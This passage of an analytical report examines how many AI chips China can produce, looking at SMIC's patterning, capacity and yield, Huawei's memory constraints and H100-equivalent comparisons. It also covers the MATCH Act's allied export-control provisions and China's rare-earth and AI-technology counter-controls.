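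SMIC appears to do this with self-aligned patterning. The fab prints temporary lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' sides. It then removes the lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each and halves the spacing of the pattern. A second round, with the walls as the temporary lines, halves the spacing again. The fins of N+3's transistors seem to start as lines 128 nm apart and finish 32 nm apart.

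One round halves the spacing from 76 nm to 38 nm, which matches one of N+3's wiring layers. The 32.5 nm layer needs two rounds. The fab must also expose a layer again to cut the long lines into separate wires, and every cut has to land within a few nanometres of its target.

These methods let SMIC fit 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. But SMIC needs more masks and more steps, with less room for error. Two invented examples show how this reduces output. If a wafer needs 40 passes through the scanners instead of 30, the same scanners can process 25% fewer wafers. If a process has 30 extra steps and each spoils 0.5% of the dies, together they spoil 14%.

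The next process, N+4, will be a limited improvement. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could be about 20% denser, but more of its layers would need two rounds of patterning. They expect the step to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the last one did.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives less than 20,000 for the whole country in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The bank UBS, cited by Tom's Hardware, is closer to the lower figure, estimating 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for everything at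 28 nm and below, of which 7 nm would be only a part.

SMIC's own accounts don't establish how many AI chips it can make. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, and *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) gives its total capacity as 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month. That equals about 500,000 wafers at 300 mm, so the advanced lines are perhaps a tenth of the total and could be full or half empty without much effect on the average.

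Huawei gets 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and its rival Cambricon gets 11%, according to *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese trade column from TMTPost. The table's estimates assume that the 43% is correct, that Huawei uses all of it for the Ascend 950, and that 80% of processors survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. The 20% and 50% yields are assumptions on either side of the 35% derived above.

| Ascend 950s per year | 20% yield | 35% yield | 50% yield |
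|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wafers a month | 1.2 million | 2.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 30,000 wafers a month | 1.8 million | 3.1 million | 4.4 million |
| 60,000 wafers a month | 3.5 million | 6.2 million | 8.9 million |

In the middle case, Huawei's 12,900 wafers a month contain 1.84 million dies, of which about 646,000 work. That is enough for 323,000 two-die processors, of which 258,000 work after packaging.

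Capacity affects the result slightly more than yield does (a factor of three against two and a half), mainly because published capacity estimates vary so widely. The table leaves out chips for the tens of millions of phones Huawei sells, which use many of the same wafers. At an assumed 30 million a year, these chips would take about 7,800 wafers a month. In the middle case, that leaves 5,100 wafers, enough for 1.2 million Ascend 950s. With SMIC's capacity at 20,000 wafers, it leaves 800, enough for fewer than 200,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than a million 950s this year, so the 20,000 figure is probably too low or out of date.

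Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that Huawei could give up phone chips with little strategic harm, because other Chinese phone brands could still have their chips made at TSMC. The November 2026 foundry rule weakens that argument, because if BIS is slow to license those orders, more phone designers will want SMIC's wafers too.

Other fabs will add to the total. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's instructions. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, from heise online, forecasts several thousand wafers a month there by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

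### Memory sets a lower ceiling

Analysts disagree about what limits production now. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to SMIC's wafers, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis point to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million processors on the memory that Huawei can get. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei itself expected the same number.

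| Processor | Memory | Likely source of the dies | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | Mostly SMIC | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory | TSMC stockpile or SMIC | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Mostly SMIC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | Mostly SMIC | 80,000 |

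The estimate therefore depends more on memory supply than on either capacity or yield. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could finish 240,000 processors, less than a sixth of the total, however many dies SMIC made. Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

Huawei avoided part of the limit by designing the 950PR for prefill, the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, which needs much calculation but relatively little memory traffic. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory, and had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. It was wrong about the total but right about processors with high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI estimates at about 800,000 in 2025 and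 750,000 in 2026.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI forecast similar numbers of processors with Chinese memory, but different amounts of memory. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 of the 910C, which takes eight stacks. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 processors is for the 950DT, which takes four, so it implies only about a million stacks in finished processors.

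SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates but assumes that CXMT reaches the 2026 rate only in December and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a processor. Together these adjustments cut the 2026 supply estimate to a quarter of what multiplying 30,000 by 12 would give.

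News of CXMT's success is mostly about ordinary memory. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, thanks to new capacity and high prices in a worldwide shortage. Those prices may also lead CXMT to keep using wafers for ordinary memory. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, reports that CXMT's fifth-generation process has entered mass production, starting with two low-power memory chips. That helps processors like the 950PR more directly than it helps the 950DT.

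Packaging capacity is the hardest limit on production to estimate. Chinese companies have decades of experience with packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that memory will run short first. If packaging runs short first instead, Epoch AI's figures for later years are upper bounds.

These limits remain even when products launch sooner. Huawei announced that it had moved its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, but admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

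### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past sales are poor evidence of how many AI chips Chinese fabs can make, because Huawei obtained 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis calculates that these would be enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs.

Huawei had sold about 600,000 of its 910B processors and 907,000 of its 910C processors by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Those processors contain 2.4 million dies, and making them would have taken about 3 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. Dies from TSMC alone could have supplied nearly all of that total.

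SMIC was also making dies, and SemiAnalysis expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would have to wait for memory. If so, Huawei has a stock of SMIC's dies as well as what remains of TSMC's, and nobody outside the company knows how many of each it has sold. A teardown found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C, but that doesn't establish what the rest of the production run contains.

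SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stockpile to run out by about June 2026. Sales of the 950 are therefore a much better measure of SMIC's output than sales of the 910C were. If Huawei ships a million 950s in a year, SMIC will have made most of the 2 million dies inside them.

### From chips to computing power

Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's performance as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual method, which divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's. The Ascend 950 is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s by this measure. The 910C does not support that format, so its figure of 0.76 is based on 16-bit calculations.

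On this measure, Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million processors into 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million processors, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Somala and Bye (2026) summarise the gap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* as a quarter of the chips with a seventh of the performance each, or about 25 times less computing power. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or about 6% at the most favourable end of the estimate.

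Epoch AI gives a lower estimate: Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This excludes the 950PR, which does not use high-bandwidth memory and which Chinese companies can probably supply in full. Adding the 750,000 950PRs to the 240,000 950DTs gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The 2% figure is the better starting point for forecasting what China could make alone.

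The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei making less than half of Nvidia's output. That can be true only if Huawei's starting output is below 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is 880,000, and a hundred times that would be 88 million, nearly four times what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship this year.

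More memory will help Huawei less over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects the computing power Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte to grow from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese makers devote 18 times as many wafers to this memory as at the end of 2026, Huawei would reach only 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

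Satellite images offer a partial check on these numbers. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs and inferred the likely chips from Huawei's sales record. They estimated that three working buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The campus would hold about 11% of all 910Cs sold, which is plausible, but the check is not independent because it uses the sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building designed for the Ascend 950 should open.

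Peak calculation rates leave out memory speed, networking and software. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%. But Nvidia's lead is larger when software is taken into account. Epoch AI says the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for one of its models on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia.

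Chinese chips seem to do better at running finished models than at training new ones. Tao quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, as saying that Ascend and Cambricon processors can already handle many tasks that involve running finished models. The open-source project vLLM Ascend lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Ascend configurations. Forecasters may therefore count most of Huawei's output when estimating how many users Chinese companies can serve, but they should discount it heavily when estimating the largest model those companies can train.

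China also gets AI chips from abroad, so neither forecast should count domestic output as its whole supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Licensed H200s have since added to that total.

### If servicing of the scanners stops

A ban on servicing, as the MATCH Act proposes, would affect both the wafer count and the yield in this calculation. There is no published estimate of how fast unserviced scanners would decline, so the rate below is invented, but SMIC's measurements show what the company could fall back on.

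N+3 would probably suffer first, because its finest layers leave the least room for misalignment. SMIC could fall back on N+2, whose wires are no closer than about 40 nm. Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply that the same circuit takes up about 22% more area on N+2. The 950's dies would grow to roughly 490 mm², their yield would drop from 35% to 28% at the same defect density, and a wafer would supply 16 processors instead of 25.

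If SMIC also strips a tenth of its original scanners for parts each year, Huawei's share in the middle case after two years is 10,300 wafers a month instead of 12,900. Huawei can then make about 400,000 Ascend 950s a year, down from 1.2 million, if it still makes 30 million phone chips. It can make 1.6 million if it gives up phone chips entirely.

The same ban would do much less harm in the first two years if SMIC really has capacity for 60,000 wafers a month, because it would make far more dies than Huawei has memory for. But CXMT also relies on imported scanners, so a ban that covered its fabs could reduce the supply of memory.

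## Judging whether the allies will follow

Whether SMIC can buy more scanners and maintain the ones it has depends largely on the Dutch and Japanese governments. The US can cut off American etching and deposition tools by itself, but those are the tools Chinese companies are best able to replace. Immersion scanners are much harder to replace, and the decisive export licence for them is Dutch. Japan matters most for the machines that coat wafers with photoresist.

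### How the three sets of rules differ

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Advanced types for all of China; anything under US jurisdiction for advanced fabs | EUV, and ASML's immersion DUV from the NXT:1970i up | 23 types of equipment |
| Whole country or particular fabs | Both, plus companies on the Entity List | Licence by type of tool; officials judge each sale | Licence by type of tool; officials judge each sale |
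| Servicing | Licence needed at advanced fabs; BIS normally refuses | Allowed | Allowed |

The governments' lists of controlled tools overlap a good deal, so they differ more in how they treat buyers. BIS presumes it will deny a license for sales to a Chinese-owned advanced fab, whereas Dutch officials may license the sale of a scanner to one. This difference helps explain why ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold more than five times as much to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 as the three big American toolmakers did.

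ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes a "major gap" in servicing controls. ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to service machines in Chinese fabs, even models they can no longer sell there, but Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not. American spare parts still need a BIS licence, which narrows the gap a little. But ASML can send its own engineers with Dutch and German parts, which is probably enough to keep most scanners accurate.

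### What the MATCH Act would require

Six Republicans and five Democrats introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The bill gives the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to draw up a list of tools and a list of facilities.

The bill's list covers any machine or component that US law can reach and that no Chinese company makes in volume to the market leader's standard. It explicitly includes all immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching tools (which work at very low temperatures), cobalt deposition tools, and the etching and deposition tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that join stacked memory chips. The United States would refuse all licences to sell or service these tools anywhere in China and would ask its allies to do the same. Existing fabs owned by non-Chinese companies, such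 as Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt.

The list of facilities covers every other advanced fab in China, as well as any site that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned, whatever it produces. The bill would bar all these facilities from receiving anything under US jurisdiction, which it extends to foreign products that contain even a trace of controlled American content or a chip made with American technology. It would also ban servicing, including remote advice, software updates and training.

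If a scanner's American content is low enough, ASML now needs only a Dutch licence to sell it to a SMIC fab that makes only 28 nm chips. The bill would end that. It would also cut off the foreign pumps, valves and power supplies that Naura and AMEC build into their tools. It could stop shipments of Japanese photoresist too, if the plant that makes the resist uses American technology. This might hurt SMIC sooner than a servicing ban, because a fab can run its scanners for a while without servicing but can't print chips without resist. Read literally, the facilities clause also covers companies that have a research or technology-transfer agreement with a named firm, so it might cover a South Korean fab that the exemption was meant to protect.

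Allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt matching controls. Any friendly country that makes a listed tool or component would count as an ally, probably including Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's optics. The two departments would then have to certify to Congress that every such country had complied, or name those that had not. Washington would have to impose its own controls on tools from a named country, either by claiming jurisdiction over the tools or by restricting what their makers may do with American parts. It could lift these controls once the country adopted its own. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was visibly changing its rules. The act would expire after five years.

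### How lawmakers have softened it

Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the first cuts to the bill, in April, to pushback from allies and American technology companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the amended House version dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools and softened the policy on servicing. It kept the 150-day deadline, the list of five chipmakers and the ban on immersion DUV tools. The concession on etching is small because BIS already restricts those tools for advanced fabs. It mainly helps mature fabs outside the five named companies.

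In June Michael Baumgartner, the bill's main House sponsor, offered a milder text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Bill of 2 April | Amendment of 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Review of tools and facilities | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
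| Sales to listed facilities | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed facilities | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

If the President signed the act on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the April text or 28 August under the June text. The extension would move the August deadline to 27 October.

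The change on servicing may matter less than it appears. The June text also requires officials to certify that American and allied applications for service licences are reviewed "under the same standard". If that means the American standard, Dutch engineers would still have to stay away from most advanced Chinese fabs.

A different clause could weaken the act considerably. It says that the act does not direct officials to impose unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack the same practical effect. Baumgartner probably wanted to protect American toolmakers from rules that their Dutch and Japanese rivals escape, but an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch government could cite the clause as a reason to do nothing.

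### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The MATCH Act has not had a floor vote of its own. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April, by 36 votes to 8 according to *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned web guide. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year.

In July, lawmakers moved to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the defence legislation, Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. That legislation nearly failed for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version the same week over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which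 oversees export controls, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Reports from 8 December seem to contradict each other because they describe different hours of that day. In the morning, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to the next year. That evening, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes the MATCH Act and that the House could vote within days.

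The act was in the defence bill, but neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, it will lapse and sponsors will have to start again.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December version was softer than the original. It would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The US would therefore still restrict allied tools through their American content, though the list of tools may be shorter. Anyone relying on the final law will need to check that list, the deadline, the wording on servicing and whether the law kept the June clause on unilateral controls.

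### What each side wants

The act's sponsors argue that the allies' looser rules let China buy equipment that American companies may not sell it. Baumgartner told Reuters that the act would keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. The 2024 sales figures support the sponsors' complaint, but the American firms lost less than it implies because they found other Chinese customers.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may export. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes the foreign ministry as calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds economic risk to the government's reasons. According to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026), the trade minister,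 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, looked mainly irritated after talks in Washington in June and planned to return on 9 and 10 December. He and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, have promised to do everything in their power to stop the MATCH Act, and the Dutch parliament has also backed ASML. None of this commits the Netherlands to keep selling, and it could adopt the same limits under Dutch law without contradicting its statements about sovereignty.

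The European Commission has a similar position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should settle export restrictions through consultation, IO+ reports.

Besides its argument that a cutoff would speed up Chinese toolmaking, ASML has a lot of money at stake. IO+, drawing on the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's own forecast implies about €8.9 billion of Chinese revenue in 2026, so the $9 billion must be most of what it sells there. (Reports that China provides a third of ASML's revenue refer to 2025.)

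ASML would probably lose less than the 20% of revenue that losing every Chinese customer would cost it. Under the April text it could still sell dry lithography machines to mature fabs outside the named groups and supply the South Korean fabs in China. In 2024, Chinese companies already on American lists accounted for about a quarter of what ASML and Tokyo Electron earned in China. If that share held for ASML in 2026, those customers would be worth about €2.2 billion, or 5% of its revenue. Counting companies added to the lists by February 2025 would roughly double both figures. ASML could also sell some of the immersion machines elsewhere, since demand is running ahead of its expansion plans.

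Japan's companies may have more to lose. Tokyo Electron earned a larger share of its 2024 revenue in China than ASML did, and Canon and Nikon sell lithography machines there too. But Japanese toolmakers are already losing Chinese sales to local rivals, so if Japan's government resisted the controls, it would be protecting a shrinking business. Japan will not necessarily take the same position as the Netherlands.

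American toolmakers would gain if their Dutch and Japanese competitors faced the same rules, but under the April bill they would also lose their own sales to mature fabs at the five named companies. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines* estimates that $19 billion of the three largest American firms' 2025 revenue is at risk. China spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, so $19 billion must be close to everything the three American firms sell there. The estimate overstates the loss in the same way as the $9 billion figure for ASML.

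### Whether US law could bind ASML

A Dutch court would be unlikely to enforce an American export rule, but Washington could stop most new sales without the court's help. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's DUV machines, and BIS could block exports of those light sources for use in scanners bound for China. Under the June amendment, officials are to consider DUV light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints, and BIS is to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, setting out the penalties. Bosch's fine for supplying Huawei shows that BIS will pursue a European company over products made in Europe.

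Servicing is harder to police. An ASML engineer who realigns a lens in Shanghai using a German part needs nothing from the United States to do the job. The June text suggests relying on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone from servicing an item they know was exported in violation of the regulations, but most of the scanners in Chinese fabs arrived legally. BIS would have to bring the scanners themselves under US law, find out about the service visits, and then penalise a company acting with its own government's consent.

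Washington's leverage is also limited. It can't credibly threaten to cut ASML off altogether, because Intel and TSMC need ASML's machines. The European Union could forbid ASML to comply, as it already does for certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Unilateral US controls would probably stop new immersion sales and reduce servicing but not end it.

### Three outcomes

The Dutch record suggests that the allies will follow on new machines, but late. After the US rules of October 2022, Japan took nine months to introduce its own controls and the Netherlands took eleven. In October 2023 BIS claimed control of two older immersion models, and the Dutch government took over their licensing eleven months later. Even the June amendment allows only about ten months, including the extension. If Congress passes the act, the most likely sequence is therefore that the United States acts alone for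 a few months, and then the Netherlands and Japan adopt rules that cover most of the same tools.

The precedent is a weaker guide to whether allies would restrict servicing. Washington's earlier requests concerned particular models, and ASML could keep servicing every machine it had sold. Under the April bill, it would have to stop servicing hundreds of installed machines.

| Layer | Allies align | US acts alone | Bill fails or loses its force |
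|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No new immersion DUV for Chinese-owned fabs; some ordinary tools for mature fabs | Much the same for ASML; some Japanese tools may get through | Immersion sales continue under Dutch licences |
| Parts and servicing | Little or none for listed fabs and Chinese toolmakers | American parts stop; some allied engineers keep working | Allied servicing continues |
| Materials | Photoresist for listed fabs may stop | Depends on Japanese suppliers | No change |
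| Wafer fabrication | SMIC's capacity shrinks as scanners wear out | Slower decline | Capacity grows with scanner imports |
| Memory | CXMT struggles to expand; South Korean fabs in China carry on | As with alignment, with more gaps | CXMT keeps expanding |

The table assumes that the final act resembles the April text. If a weaker act only required licences, the result would depend on whoever reviewed the applications. Under a weaker act, or if the bill failed, BIS could still restrict American parts by letter, and the US government could keep negotiating with the Dutch government over individual tool models.

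Even if the allies aligned completely with US controls, the supply chains would not fully split. China would no longer buy immersion scanners from the US side, but it would still need them until Aishengna or another Chinese company could supply working ones in quantity. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would also keep some mature-node customers.

Chinese fabs would have a strong reason to stock up before the deadline, as they seem to have done before the Dutch licensing rule of 2023. Both the April and June texts require officials who extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. ASML sold China nearly 250 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024. At that rate it could deliver about 100 in 150 days, or about 200 in 300, unless the Dutch government held back licences.

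## Checking what each side still needs from China

China can also split the supply chains, by refusing to sell materials and components or by refusing to buy chips. Beijing uses some of these measures as leverage, restricting something the other side needs so that it can trade the restriction away. It uses others to withdraw from a trade it no longer wants to depend on. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether Beijing eases a measure after Washington makes a concession, since it has a reason to do so only if the measure was meant as leverage.

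### Metals and magnets

China makes nearly all of the world's raw gallium, but silicon processors need very little of it. Gallium compounds go into power chips, radio chips and radar, and germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. If both metals ran short, a fab could keep making processors for some time, but server makers would struggle to get power supplies and optical links.

Rare earths matter to chipmaking mainly because the tools contain them. Magnets that contain dysprosium and terbium keep their strength when hot, which suits them to the motors in precision machines. Yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching chambers from corrosive gases. China has required export licences for these three rare earths, along with four others, since April 2025.

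On 9 October 2025 China went much further. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) describes six announcements covering rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials such as industrial diamond. Some of the rules applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. A foreign-made magnet could need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Officials were to decide case by case on applications to use the materials for logic chips at 14 nm or less, memory with 256 layers or more, or the tools that make them.

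China had prepared the legal basis for these rules a year earlier. They resemble the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, but Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* points out that the Chinese regulations say only that the commerce ministry "may" require a licence for foreign-made goods. The ministry can therefore decide when to use the power.

The timing of the announcements suggests that China was using them as leverage. Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that they came ten days after BIS published its affiliates rule, and a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to it. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that autumn, each government suspended its new rules for a year.

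When the year ran out, Beijing extended its suspensions only briefly. On 9 November 2026 it prolonged the suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington had chosen the same date for the affiliates rule. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports a separate extension for gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January. A Chinese trade researcher quoted there called that extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility", while Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) called the rare-earth extension "a reminder of who holds the switch". Both descriptions are consistent with Beijing wanting to keep its leverage while it negotiates.

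| Chinese control | What it exposes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Power and radio chips, optical parts, cutting and polishing | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to US military users | Defence electronics | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | Motors in tools, etching chambers | In force since April 2025 |
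| October 2025 rules on five more rare earths, processing equipment and foreign-made goods | Lasers, optical links, new refineries abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Limits on exporting gallium extraction technology | New gallium plants abroad | In force |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to ten more US organisations | US rare earth producers, drone and defence companies | Took effect on 22 June 2026 |
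| Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Stacked-chip design, flash memory, AI models | Draft, with some registration already required |

China imposed the June ban to retaliate against Washington for naming more Chinese companies as linked to China's military. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names the ten organisations, most of which make drones or defence equipment. But the list also includes MP Materials, which runs the only large rare earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which is developing American magnet production. The ban also forbids companies in other countries from passing on Chinese dual-use goods to any of the ten.

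Beijing can slow efforts to build a substitute for its exports by listing those two companies. Its limits on gallium extraction technology, described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, have the same effect. Washington does much the same when it restricts parts for Chinese toolmakers.

There is no reliable single figure for how long it would take to replace Chinese supplies. For gallium, two to three years is a reasonable guess, because it is a by-product of refining bauxite and existing refineries can add a unit to recover it. Separating dysprosium and terbium is harder. The Australian company Lynas began doing it in Malaysia in 2025, but matching China's volume will probably take most of a decade. Stocks and early supplies from outside China could protect chipmaking well before the car industry, because chip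 toolmakers need only small quantities and a company selling a $60 million scanner can outbid a carmaker for magnets.

### The draft controls on AI technology

The draft of 16 October 2026 covers know-how instead of materials. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists restrictions on the design of 2.5D and 3D AI chips and of 3D flash memory. A 2.5D design puts a processor and its memory side by side on a shared base, while a 3D design stacks them. Companies on the US side lead in most of this work, so they would lose little. Flash memory is a possible exception, because Samsung reportedly licensed patents from YMTC in 2025 for bonding memory wafers. If Samsung lost access to later versions of the technology, it would have to design around them.

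Chinese chip designers may face more risk, because a company that sends a stacked chip to a foreign foundry might need Beijing's permission as well as Washington's, depending on how officials interpret "design technology".

The other entries mostly concern AI models and agents. 荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft would restrict the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. But technology that a company has already released openly is exempt. Access through apps and programming interfaces is also exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so foreign users could keep using most Chinese models.

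The draft's background suggests it is meant more to keep companies in China than to threaten foreign buyers. 荣 traces it partly to the case of Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developers moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters must already register some transfers.

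### Limits on buying Nvidia chips

Beijing has used informal instructions and customs checks to limit purchases of AI chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a processor Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The next month it reported that customs officers had stepped up inspections for Nvidia chips at major ports. In January 2026, just as BIS eased its policy on the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents the chip was not allowed in.

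The policy has since softened, but only for some uses. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. Chinese processors can already do much of the work of running models, so Beijing is reducing its reliance on imports there while still allowing limited imports for training, where it lacks a substitute.

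The companies themselves want to buy much more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds* (2026) reports that the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year. It adds that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. The order is worth more than $35 billion at list price, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200-generation chips in China in the quarter to October. Beijing could still stop the cards at the border, as it tried to with the RTX Pro 6000D. If it lets most of them in, the claim that China is giving up American chips will look much weaker.

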